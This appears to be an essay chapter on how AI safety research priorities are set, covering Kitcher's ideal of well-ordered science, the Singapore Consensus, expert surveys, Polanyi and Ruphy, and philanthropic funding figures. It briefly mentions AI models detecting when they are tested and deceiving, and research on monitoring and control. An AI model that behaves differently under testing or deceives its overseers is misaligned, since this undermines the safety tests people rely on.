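Even as a source of advice, the deliberators are only useful if the person describing their choices isn't simply describing his own. Jamieson, in his review for Issues in Science and Technology, suspected that Kitcher had not kept the two apart. Kitcher believed that well-ordered science would not make the worst-off people worse off. Jamieson imagined a policy that enormously benefited everyone except the very worst off, who would lose so little that they would hardly notice. He could see no reason for ideal deliberators to reject it that did not assume the conclusion. Nor could he see what would stop them from abandoning cosmology for cosmetology, though he admitted to exaggerating.

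Jamieson traced the problem to two ways of judging an outcome. Judging it by its content requires a list of good outcomes that other people will dispute, while judging it by the process that produced it means accepting some outcomes one dislikes. People may be tempted to avoid both problems by supposing that a fair process will produce only outcomes they already like. Richardson similarly wonders whether Kitcher's claim in the 2011 book that certain points would have to figure in any ideal deliberation is just an elaborate way of calling them obviously important.

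Jamieson offered his points as invitations to develop the idea, not as serious criticisms. Kitcher's 2011 account partly answers him, since mutually engaged deliberators would not readily impose a loss on the poorest. But they reach this conclusion because Kitcher has described them as egalitarians. Their choice therefore gives readers who reject egalitarianism no reason to agree, and egalitarian readers could argue for the poor directly.

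The same temptation exists in disputes about AI. A researcher who fears extinction and a colleague who studies biased software can each easily imagine that informed people would share her priorities. Nobody can ask the imagined deliberators, so neither researcher risks hearing that she is wrong. A real assembly could disagree with either of them, even though its judgement would fall short of the ideal.

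### Research inside companies

The philosopher Helen Longino responded to Kitcher's *Science, Truth, and Democracy* in *Science and the Common Good* (2002). She pointed out that private companies were paying for more and more research, and asked on what grounds such research could count as well-ordered. Kitcher found this "a somewhat peculiar question". He wrote that anyone committed to the ideal should strenuously resist the privatisation of research, because markets respond to the untutored wishes of the rich and powerful. He complained that markets produce more investment in reducing obesity and halting hair loss than in finding a vaccine for tuberculosis. He considered it a strength of his ideal that it treats privatisation as a disaster.

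The ideal gives a clear verdict here, and a legislature could use it when deciding where to spend public money. But "resist" is little help when companies already do much of the research, as they do in AI. A company that has built a model usually decides who may examine it before release and what they may look at. A public agency with an excellent agenda could therefore be unable to carry out the parts that require access to unreleased models. It might pay academics to study openly available models instead, ask the legislature to compel access, or leave some questions to the companies' own staff. Kitcher's ideal provides no way to rank these second-best arrangements. The agency would also have to guess which harms the companies will neglect. A developer has an obvious commercial reason to study failures that annoy its customers, and a weaker one to study harms to people who never use its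 products.

Jamieson likewise wanted to know how the ideal would work alongside patents, multinational corporations and privately sponsored research. Larroulet Philippi reports that Manuela Fernández Pinto, another philosopher of science, took up Longino's criticism in more detail in 2015. But Fernández Pinto's *Commercialization and the Limits of Critical Contextual Empiricism* examines two of Longino's own norms for effective criticism and finds that they too have important limitations as a guide for current research. Readers who reject Kitcher's ideal because of commercial science therefore can't easily replace it with Longino's theory of science.

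### Harms without a common scale

The problem of comparing unlike fields is older than Kitcher's ideal. In *Criteria for scientific choice*, Alvin Weinberg (1964) of Oak Ridge National Laboratory expected science's demands to reach the limit of what society could afford. He thought governments would then have to choose between fields such as high-energy physics and oceanography, which are "often incommensurable", with no common measure. He hoped to formulate a scale of values that might help. Hellström and Jacob (2012), in *Revisiting 'Weinberg's Choice'*, consider many of his points still relevant to setting priorities. Larroulet Philippi thinks Kitcher's deliberators face Weinberg's problem in full, because they must divide money among all the sciences at once.

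The harms that AI might cause are just as unlike one another. One obvious candidate for a common scale is the expected number of deaths, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. If AI has a 0.01% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected number is

0.0001 × 8,000,000,000 = 800,000 deaths.

If the chance is 10%, it is 800 million, a thousand times as many. Both figures are for the same event, so the whole difference comes from the probability.

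For comparison, an invented example of misuse is a 5% chance over the same period of an engineered epidemic that would kill 100 million people, which comes to 5 million expected deaths. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.01% will rank the epidemic higher, and someone who puts it at 10% will rank extinction far higher. The order changes at 0.0625%, or one chance in 1,600. These two people may agree on every moral question, but their different estimates of the chance of extinction determine their rankings before they have any reason to discuss values.

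But the scale contains value judgements, which the two people happen to share. Counting only deaths leaves out all the people who would never be born if humanity died out. A deliberator who considers extinction 1,000 times as bad as the deaths alone would give a 0.01% chance of it as much weight as a simple count of deaths gives a 10% chance. The scale also gives almost no weight to harms that seldom kill, such as discrimination. To include these, the deliberators would have to say how many unfair loan denials are as bad as one death, and some might reasonably refuse to answer.

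Kitcher's best reply is probably that deliberators can choose without a common scale. A family can decide between repairing the roof and sending a daughter to university without a unit for measuring both. Deliberators could likewise compare whole agendas, discuss what each would leave undone, and vote. This seems right as an account of how people decide. But Kitcher's ideal depends on outsiders predicting what the deliberators would choose, and this becomes harder the less their choice depends on a stated scale.

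### People abroad and people not yet born

Kitcher's 2011 deliberators represent everyone, including people in other countries and people not yet born. Larroulet Philippi supports this reading with an argument from the political theorist Robert Goodin. Goodin argues that if a body could make decisions that would affect everyone's interests, then everyone's interests are already affected, whatever the body decides. This applies to setting a research agenda, because a project that a funder rejects may matter as much to somebody as one it accepts.

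For people abroad, the difficulty is mostly practical, because organisers can ask them what they want, at some expense. A research programme in one country may produce safeguards that protect people in many others, or may ignore a problem that only speakers of other languages encounter. Until organisers consult these people, a national assembly on AI risks can represent only its own nation, and its members should at least hear evidence about effects elsewhere.

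Nobody can consult people who do not exist yet, which gives those who worry most about human extinction an argument against leaving AI priorities to the present public. Voters today may care much more about their grandchildren than about people living 500 years from now. If there will be many such people, even a majority of today's population is a small and privileged minority of everyone affected. On this view, unelected specialists who put extinction first may represent humanity better than a parliament does.

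The argument is right that future people lack representation, but it doesn't follow that the specialists represent them. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 billion people are born over the next thousand years. If seats in the deliberation were allotted in proportion, the eight billion people alive now would have one seat in eleven. Living people would have to fill the other ten too and guess what future people would want, so the outcome would depend almost entirely on who did the guessing. Future people presumably want to be safe from extinction, but they may also want to inherit fair institutions and a public able to tell truth from fabrication, and research on AI could serve those wishes too. Nobody can check whether a self-appointed representative has weighed these wishes properly. The number of future people also depends partly on the decision itself, and philosophers disagree about whether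 someone who might never exist can have a claim to be born.

Another defence of the specialists, which doesn't claim that they represent the future, is that people with different moral outlooks could each concentrate on the part of public life they care about most. All of them might then be better satisfied than if every field reflected the full range of outlooks in society. A field that studies extinction would attract people who think extinction matters enormously, while other outlooks prevailed in medicine or education. This is reasonable as long as the effects stay within the field, but less so when research leads to policies that everyone has to live with, such as worldwide surveillance to stop anyone from building a dangerous system. People who would be burdened by such a policy have a strong claim to be heard before it is ready, including when researchers decide whether to develop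 it.

A modest remedy would be to assign some members of a real assembly to argue for future people and require them to explain their guesses in public. The other members could then challenge those guesses, which they cannot do when the same assumptions are left unstated in an expert's ranking.

### Trust in scientists and actual procedures

In *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, Irzık and Kurtulmus concede that the main objections to Kitcher's hypothetical deliberation have force. They think his later work still deserves attention because it aims to restore public trust and includes practical proposals that most critics have ignored. Kitcher adapts deliberative polling so that experts first explain the scientific consensus to a representative group of citizens. The group then hears challenges to the consensus and the experts' answers. If the members resolve all their doubts,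 they report a unanimous verdict to the public. The proposal is more about whether people accept findings than about which problems scientists study, but priorities for AI safety depend heavily on findings that most people have to take on trust.

Irzık and Kurtulmus distinguish basic from enhanced trust. A person has well-placed basic trust in a scientist's claim when the claim comes honestly from reliable research and she has good reasons to believe that it does. Enhanced trust requires more when public welfare is at stake. A scientist must decide how much evidence is enough in view of the harm that wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting a claim would do. For a member of the public to have enhanced trust, the scientist must also weigh these two mistakes as she would, and she must have good reasons to think so.

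Their main example is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism. Public health scientists worry about wrongly rejecting this claim, because fewer vaccinations could expose a whole population to disease. A parent whose child is already protected by other people's vaccinations may worry more about wrongly accepting it. Because the parent and the scientists weigh these mistakes differently, the parent lacks enhanced trust in the scientists, but can still believe that the research was honest and competent.

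Tests of AI models raise the same issue. Suppose a company's scientists report that a new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. Missing a danger may badly harm the public, while a false alarm loses the company sales. Someone could trust the scientists to run the tests well and report them truthfully, but still think they demand too little evidence before calling a model safe. More information about the tests would not remove that disagreement.

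Kitcher hoped that people could come to trust science by recognising and accepting its methods. Douglas objected that someone who can evaluate the methods does not need trust. Irzık and Kurtulmus answer that scientists who understand a laboratory's methods still have to trust it to report its results truthfully. But they agree that Kitcher asks too much of citizens, most of whom could not master the evidence on climate change in a few days or weeks. Citizens can more easily check whether an expert has a conflict of interest, shares data and responds to criticism.

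Trust also depends on who the scientists are. From 1932 to 1972, researchers in the Tuskegee study observed untreated syphilis in 400 African-American men while concealing the diagnosis from them. Irzık and Kurtulmus are not surprised if groups with such a history want more evidence of good will than others. They recommend tutors from varied backgrounds who have real influence in their fields. They want the tutors to learn from the citizens as well as teach them, because they think one-way tutoring "smacks of indoctrination".

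Despite his objections, Keren sees a use for deliberative polls. Scientists and the public differ in both knowledge and interests, so when they disagree it is hard to tell which difference explains it. A briefed sample of citizens has roughly the public's interests but more of the scientists' knowledge. If briefed citizens come to share AI specialists' fear of losing control of AI, the rest of the public has some reason to think it has missed something. If they do not, the specialists should ask whether the disagreement comes from distrust or from a difference in interests.

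Other philosophers would use real procedures to make the decision itself. Brown observes that John Dewey, whom Kitcher claims to follow, would have preferred actual public engagement even when its results differed significantly from the ideal. Richardson argues that citizens cannot deliberate together about their ends unless representative bodies have the power to decide important matters, a power that Kitcher's citizen juries would mostly lack. Larroulet Philippi notes that Kitcher does seem to favour real procedures for simpler questions, such as rules for experiments on animals. In AI safety, a comparably limited question might be how much risk of missing a danger to accept in a particular kind of test.

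Convening a mini-public avoids the need to guess what imaginary people would choose, but it has the faults of real deliberation, including ignorance, expense and the absence of most of the people affected. A mini-public also has less authority than it may appear to have. Only its members have deliberated and decided, so for everyone else the result is still only what they might have thought if they had taken part. Keren's objection therefore applies until a body with democratic authority, such as an elected legislature, agrees to act on the mini-public's decision.

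## How experts set AI safety priorities

Experts have written most agendas for AI safety research. The main international one is the Singapore Consensus, which researchers, company staff and officials drew up in 2025 and revised in 2026. This process comes close to what Kitcher calls internal elitism, although some participants worked for companies and governments that also fund research.

### How the Singapore Consensus took shape

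A planning committee of eight academics from the United States, China, Canada and Singapore drafted the first *Singapore Consensus* (2025). The draft drew on the *International AI Safety Report* and more than a dozen existing lists of research priorities, including those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and a British government institute. The committee sent it to everyone attending a conference in Singapore on 26 April 2025. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, and the organisers revised the text several times in response to written and spoken comments. They wanted to record what a varied group of researchers could broadly agree on.

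The result divides technical research into three areas. Risk assessment covers methods for measuring how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers ways of specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking that it works as specified. Control covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves. The organisers left out policy research and concentrated on general-purpose AI, so the priorities largely exclude a program that only predicts whether defendants will reoffend.

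A committee that starts from existing lists works quickly and is unlikely to overlook a problem that several laboratories already care about. But a problem missing from all those lists is included only if someone at the conference raises it. AI companies could also influence the result twice, first through their published lists and then through the employees who attended, though they spoke for themselves and not their employers.

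The second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, again had more than 100 contributors, this time from 13 countries. The organisers updated the 2025 text and sent it to the participants and to a steering committee that had grown to 14 members. The committee now included people from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and from a Singaporean government agency.

The largest change concerned societal resilience, which is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm that nobody prevented. In 2025 resilience was a subsection of the control area. Over the next year incidents of misuse and malfunction multiplied, and the contributors concluded that prevention was not enough and made resilience a fourth area. It includes tracking how AI systems spread, reporting incidents, and giving AI agents (programs that act with little supervision) identities that others can check. The practical suggestions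 include screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing vulnerable software faster. The experts changed the structure of their agenda within 13 months in response to events outside their laboratories, which counts in favour of the process.

The 2026 edition also identifies urgent research in seven policy areas, from cyberattacks and biological weapons to users' mental health and loss of control, without ranking the areas against one another. Its contributors report a high level of agreement on priorities, but acknowledge that not all of them agree on how to prioritise the listed objectives. Both can be true because people seeking consensus can agree on a list more easily than on a ranking. A specialist in biological weapons can accept a passage on chatbots and mental health without harming her own work, and a mental health researcher can likewise accept a passage on biological weapons.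 They would have found it much harder to agree if the organisers had asked them whose budget should shrink.

The Singapore Consensus also leaves open how much money and how many people each problem should receive. A doctoral student can still use it to find a worthwhile topic, but it is much less useful to trustees who can fund only one more team and must choose between listed problems such as emotional dependence and loss of control.

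The priorities also depend on which experts are consulted. In November 2024 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and Columbia University brought together more than 45 experts who mostly favoured open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that a working group of twelve spent six weeks on a 40-page background paper before the meeting. The full group settled on five priorities, including more participation by the communities that AI harms most. These experts see openness mainly as a way to make AI safer, because outsiders can inspect an open model and build their own safeguards. The 2026 Singapore Consensus mentions benefits for research too, but it presents open models chiefly as a source of risk, since anyone can remove their safeguards. Both groups had relevant expertise, so an outsider who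 knew only that experts had set the priorities could not tell which agenda to expect.

### Two surveys that produce a ranking

Some researchers have asked experts to rank AI risks directly. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The table shows the five risks with the highest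 average severity if nobody adds new safeguards.

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

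"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse or malfunction. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. The panel considered all five risks serious. Their mean ratings differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, and the intervals overlap, so a funder could not use these figures to choose between dangerous capabilities and power centralisation.

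The panel also answered a simpler question, in which everyone saw all 24 risks and picked the three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of the panel, about twice the 12.5% (3 ÷ 24) expected if the experts had picked at random. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but twentieth for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have been weighing concerns that the severity scale does not fully capture, or that some risks outside their own fields were more salient to them.

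The sample is limited because about 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do. For a research funder, the most important gap is that Saeri and colleagues did not ask about tractability. The experts did estimate how much practical, cost-effective precautions would help, lowering their estimate for weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%. But a high estimate has more room to fall than a low one, so the size of the drop is a poor measure of tractability.

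Tractability was half of an earlier survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research, and 53 took part. On a scale from 1 to 5, they said how far they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. The first answer gave a score for importance and the second a score for tractability:

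promise = importance × tractability.

Research on predicting which new abilities will appear as models grow came first, scoring 21.25 out of a possible 25 (5.00 × 4.25). Tests of whether models can help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons came second with 20.22, and tests for deception and related behaviour came third with 20.19. But only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, its score would have been 19.83 and it would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues left 29 areas out of the ranking because too few people rated them, and advise readers to treat the results as a rough guide.

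The scale has another weakness that a larger sample would not fix. A researcher who thinks a problem could kill everyone can give no stronger answer than "strongly agree" that solving it matters, which counts as 5. A colleague who thinks it could kill 200 people can give the same answer. The scale therefore doesn't capture the kind of disagreement that led one trustee to fund work on control and another to fund work on dependence. It is more reliable for judging which projects are ready for funding than how much is at stake.

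Both surveys mostly asked people to rate the subjects they knew. This avoids uninformed answers, but different people often rated cyberattacks and privacy, and specialists may be especially worried about their own subject. A difference between two subjects' average ratings may therefore reflect a difference between the two groups of specialists who rated them.

The surveys also contain value judgements that their participants did not make. Saeri and colleagues put a million deaths at the same level as losses of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. O'Brien and colleagues set their threshold for severe harm at 100 deaths or $10 billion, which is $100 million per death. Neither team meant to put a price on a life, and any scale for such different harms will be rough. But the two ratios differ by a factor of 1,000, and expertise in AI does not help in choosing between them. The choice also affects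 what the results mean, because a cyberattack that killed nobody but cost $150 billion would be a catastrophe on Saeri and colleagues' scale. The panel's 21% is therefore not the chance of a million deaths.

### Polanyi's argument for leaving scientists alone

The classic argument for letting scientists choose their own problems comes from *The Republic of Science* (1962) by Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi imagined a group of helpers who have to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each takes a share of the pieces into a separate room, hardly any will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the group can do no better than that person could alone. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another and each responds to the latest piece someone else has fitted. The person most competent to take a step then takes it, and the picture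 emerges without anyone planning it.

Scientists do the same, according to Polanyi, by reading one another's published results. Each scientist understands only a tiny part of science but can judge work in neighbouring fields, and these overlaps spread common standards from astronomy to medicine. He thought funders should follow those standards and support the most able scientists in the fastest-growing fields. He argued that outsiders can stop or damage the progress of science but can't steer it towards the public good, because nobody can foresee what will be useful. In January 1945 a radio programme asked Polanyi and Bertrand Russell about technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of any, though the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

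This argument supports choices made by individual scientists more than choices made by committees of them. Polanyi gave the example of the Royal Society's attempt in 1945 and 1946 to list subjects that British universities were neglecting. He helped to compile the list for chemistry and found the result vague and trivial. The society eventually recommended seven new schools of research, to almost no effect. One of the chemists' recommendations was for a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody at Manchester, where Polanyi was a professor of chemistry, mentioned it to him. He would probably have expected the Singapore conference to have as little effect. However, the Singapore Consensus is only advice, and researchers lose nothing by ignoring it.

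Polanyi's account of how scientists coordinate fits AI safety research imperfectly. It requires scientists to be able to see the state of their shared work, but AI companies use their most capable models internally before releasing them, and outsiders learn only part of what happens. Polanyi also set aside research in industrial and government laboratories, where much AI safety work takes place, and allowed that scientists might willingly turn to public tasks in an emergency. Because he was explaining how to advance science, he valued work for its plausibility, accuracy, importance to theory, interest of subject and originality, but not for how much harm it might prevent. Repeating a safety test in 40 languages would score badly for originality, even though it could protect a great many people.

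His argument applies best to tractability, because researchers working on a problem can see which next step might succeed and outsiders cannot. In the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, for example, controlling access to AI models scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Lay people might guess that this work matters, but they could not tell that specialists doubt $10 million would achieve much. If they ignored specialists' advice, they could easily spend the money on a problem that was not yet tractable.

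### Problems that come from outside a field

In *Toward More Inclusive Science*, the philosopher Stéphanie Ruphy distinguishes endogenous problems, which arise inside a field, from exogenous problems, which society brings to it. Physicists looked for the Higgs boson because their own theories predicted it, and they alone judged that the search was worthwhile. The need for clean energy comes from outside any one science, so other people's interests help determine how urgent it is.

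Ruphy accepts that scientists are the right people to judge endogenous problems. But an excellent physicist may not know which exogenous problems her society most needs to solve. Social scientists might help find out what people need, but they play only a marginal part in setting the main priorities. Her example of current practice is France's Strategic Research Council, which consists mostly of distinguished scientists, with a few representatives of large companies and three elected politicians. The Singapore meetings had a similar mixture, with officials and campaigners instead of elected politicians. The Delphi panel judged users and the wider public to be the people most vulnerable to AI risks, but its own members qualified through their professional experience or publications.

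She concedes to her opponents that exogenous problems are often harder to solve, because someone first has to turn a social need into a question that researchers can answer. Richard Feynman said in 1955 that scientists had no magic formula for social problems and usually got nowhere with them. For example, before researchers can study how to make chatbots less harmful to lonely teenagers, they have to decide what to measure, for how long and compared with what.

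Ruphy replies to Polanyi that a society may reasonably accept this loss of efficiency. When people urgently need better batteries, the chance that some unrelated project will produce the next laser in 40 years is a weak reason to make them wait. She also doubts that problems set from outside science make research less fertile, because working on them may also lead to unexpected results. Even if Polanyi were right about that, she thinks the choice between faster scientific progress and quicker help with a pressing problem is political, and scientists have no special right to make it.

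This argument is persuasive about who should decide what research is for, but the distinction is harder to draw in AI safety than in her examples. Researchers discovered in their own work that models can detect when they are being tested. Few people outside the field would have thought to ask for research on this, so the problem looks endogenous, yet it matters to anyone who relies on a safety test. An agenda based only on the public's requests would have missed it, at least at first. Experts are therefore needed to find problems and explain why they matter.

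### A complaint from 2023 and the list of 2026

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House's science office, made a related complaint about AI safety in particular. At the time, the British government was putting £100 million into a new AI taskforce, and large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. Lazar and Nelson thought researchers could not answer the critical questions with the prevailing technical agenda, and called for a sociotechnical approach. This means studying an AI system together with the people, companies and institutions around it, including their incentives and their power over one another.

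Lazar helped organise a workshop at Stanford that November. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes a discussion there about who was missing from the field. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA, traced the AI safety community's close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and to related movements. Shared beliefs had helped the community organise and spread its ideas quickly, but it risked excluding people who did not share them.

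Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, used a result from technical AI safety to argue for wider participation. Suppose an AI system pursues a goal that leaves out some of the things its user cares about. Under certain assumptions, the system will keep taking resources from whatever the goal omits, and the user will end up worse off. Hadfield-Menell extended this argument from omitted things to omitted people. An invented example shows how it might apply to research. Ten researchers work on five problems, two on each, and each problem matters to a different group of people. A planner who consults only four of the groups can please all four by moving the fifth problem's researchers to theirs. The fifth group then has less research than before the planning. Some of the audience pointed out that the argument is weaker if the things people care about are connected. For instance,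 research on one group's problem might also help another group.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus addresses part of the 2023 complaint. Its section on resilience extends beyond the model to the society that uses it, and the paper calls for research on how AI affects education, work, equality and political radicalisation. Users' mental health is one of its seven policy areas. It also warns that technical solutions will be far from sufficient, and that some recent incidents happened because companies had too little market incentive to adopt preventive measures researchers had known about for years.

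In other respects the list is still the kind Lazar and Nelson objected to. It still excludes policy research, and neither discrimination nor employment is one of its seven areas. This may partly reflect how the field sees itself. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) starts from the idea that AI safety research is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. It argues that this idea is in tension with researchers' tendency to describe their goal in terms of catastrophes from future systems. A technical agenda is easier to defend as a division of labour, since the people who met in Singapore were mostly well placed to judge technical work. But funders who treated it as a complete agenda would neglect much of what other experts fear.

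The Delphi study's panel put competitive dynamics and power centralisation among the five most severe risks, and power centralisation was the second most common choice when members named their three greatest concerns. Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards on models cannot resolve these problems, which call for measures such as competition policy and protection for workers. The Singapore Consensus proposes related research on institutions that would stop AI from gradually taking power away from people. But research on how competition law might keep a few AI companies from becoming too powerful falls outside its scope, even though the panel put that risk among the most severe.

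## How funders set AI safety priorities

The Singapore Consensus lists research problems but has no budget, so a researcher who wants to work on one of them needs a funder who agrees to pay for a salary and computing power. Outside the AI companies, a few very rich donors and the specialists they employ make many of these funding decisions. Kitcher would call this arrangement external elitism. It determines how much money each problem receives, which the experts' lists do not specify.

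### From a donor's aims to a researcher's job

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and its mission is to help others as much as it can. Its staff pursue this mission through about a dozen cause areas, which have included AI safety since 2015. Within each area, they judge which research would help most, then publish a call for proposals or approach people they want to fund. Grantees hire researchers, who write papers.

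Alexander Berger describes one such cycle in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). In early 2025 the technical safety team noticed that more capable models had made safety experiments easier. It concluded that the field now had enough promising ideas but was short of money and people, so it issued a detailed call for proposals on several lines of research. Its grants for technical safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Researchers could still pursue other ideas, but those who read the call knew which ones were most likely to be funded.

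Staff can also seek out grantees. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which seeks founders for new AI safety organisations and offers them from $200,000 to more than $200 million. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from an online funding platform, Coefficient lists projects it wants and automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. The filter would probably reject a proposal to study biased hiring software before anyone read it.

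A small early grant can shape a field for years. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students were running as a side project. Its first cohort had five fellows. The programme, now called MATS, trains several cohorts a year of about 100 people each, and it reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Funding also creates research jobs directly. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments that FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, obtained in 2025 from Coefficient and several other funders. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, working on problems such as deception by AI models.

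Some of these researchers will later help write experts' lists and answer surveys about tractability, and they will know most about the problems they were paid to study. Some people are also both funders and experts. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who made his fortune with Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund and contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. JueYan Zhang, who runs a fund for urgent AI safety projects, sits on the advisory board of a programme at Schmidt Sciences, another funder. It isn't improper for donors to learn the subject they fund, but agreement between experts and funders about priorities is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views separately.

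### Size, tractability and neglectedness

Funders influenced by effective altruism often compare problems by size, tractability and neglectedness, which is how little work a problem receives relative to its size. A common way to combine them is

good done by an extra dollar = size × tractability × neglectedness.

The multiplication works only if each term is defined precisely. Size is the good that solving the whole problem would do. Tractability is the percentage of the problem that researchers would solve for each 1% increase in resources. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases those resources, so it falls as other funders contribute. Size covers the severity and likelihood of the risk, which a foundation's trustees have to estimate anyway. Multiplying the other two terms gives the share of the risk that an extra dollar of research would remove.

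Extra money can do more good on a smaller problem if that problem receives much less funding. In an invented example, one problem causes 100 units of harm and receives $200 million a year, while another causes 20 units and receives $10 million. For both, a 10% increase in funding would remove 1% of the harm. An extra $1 million increases the larger problem's funding by 0.5%, which removes 0.05% of its harm, or 0.05 units. The same amount increases the smaller problem's funding by 10%, which removes 1% of its harm, or 0.2 units, four times as much.

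Coefficient used this reasoning to enter AI safety seven years before the release of ChatGPT, when very few philanthropists were interested. The reasoning can also mislead funders, because a problem may receive little money when nobody can make progress on it. The formula accounts for this only if funders estimate tractability honestly. Dollars also don't all have the same effect. If an experiment needs $5 million of computing, the first million achieves nothing without the rest.

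Coefficient Giving has traditionally tried to equalise returns across its funds, moving money whenever the last dollar would do more good in another fund. Berger now thinks this can distract staff from larger ambitions. Many of the best grants became possible only after staff recruited a founder or helped create an organisation, so there was no proposal to compare with others beforehand.

A dominant funder also creates some of the neglect it measures. By early 2025 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz give, had stopped funding several kinds of work, including research on whether digital minds might be sentient. Under the formula, its withdrawal made that work more attractive to other funders. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has run a private fund for the digital minds research, and a Swiss non-profit called Macroscopic supports work on the welfare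 of AI systems. Neglectedness is a useful guide when other funders can fill the gap, but much less useful when most grantees depend on one organisation.

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses

The Survival and Flourishing Fund chooses grants through an unusual method called the S-process. About 40 "speculators" each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for quickly approving small grants. Receiving one guarantees an applicant a place in the main round, where part-time recommenders estimate how much good the first dollar would do at each organisation and how fast the benefit would fall as more money arrived. The recommenders discuss and revise their estimates, while software simulates what each of them would fund with a share of the budget.

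The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains that a project needs to excite at least one recommender, but not all of them. The next table uses invented scores to show why this matters. In it, three recommenders each direct $1 million, and four projects each need $1 million.

| Project | Recommender 1 | Recommender 2 | Recommender 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
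| A better safety test | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| A study of chatbot users | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Improved research software | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| A speculative theory | 9 | 1 | 1 | 3.7 |

A committee that went by average scores would fund the software, the safety test and the study of users, and reject the theory. If the recommenders spend their shares in turn, the first pays for the theory, the second for the safety test and the third for the study of users. The software gets nothing, although everybody found it acceptable. This method lets unusual ideas get funded, but it also lets one recommender with bad judgement fund a project that the other two think is worthless.

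The funders can still depart from the recommendations, and they set the recommenders' goals. For 2026, Tallinn's stated priorities included speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also set up a "Freedom Track" on concentrations of authority and a "Fairness Track" on using AI to empower the disempowered, and expected to distribute $2 million to $4 million through each. According to Manifund, the Freedom Track accounted for $31.22 million of the $63.13 million recommended, more than any other track.

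The chief executive of the company that administers the round acknowledged confusion, delays and complaints from evaluators, and said that some applications the evaluators had recommended did not go forward. Even a carefully designed procedure leaves funders and administrators considerable discretion.

### The figures for 2025 and 2026

Nobody publishes official accounts for AI safety funding as a whole. The best available figures are estimates by the person who compiles Manifund's bulletin, who says they are often best guesses. They are in millions of dollars and date from 1 November 2026.

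| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Astralis Foundation | no estimate | 100 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

Coefficient gave $409 million of the $566 million listed for 2025, or about 72%. Some money may be counted twice, because funders also give through one another. Zhang's fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, but removing these raises Coefficient's share by only a fraction of a percentage point. The definition of AI safety affects the share more. The $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for global catastrophic risks in general, and without it the share would be 67%. Astralis raised and spent more than $30 million in its first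 18 months. If all of that fell in 2025, including it would lower Coefficient's share from 72% to 69%.

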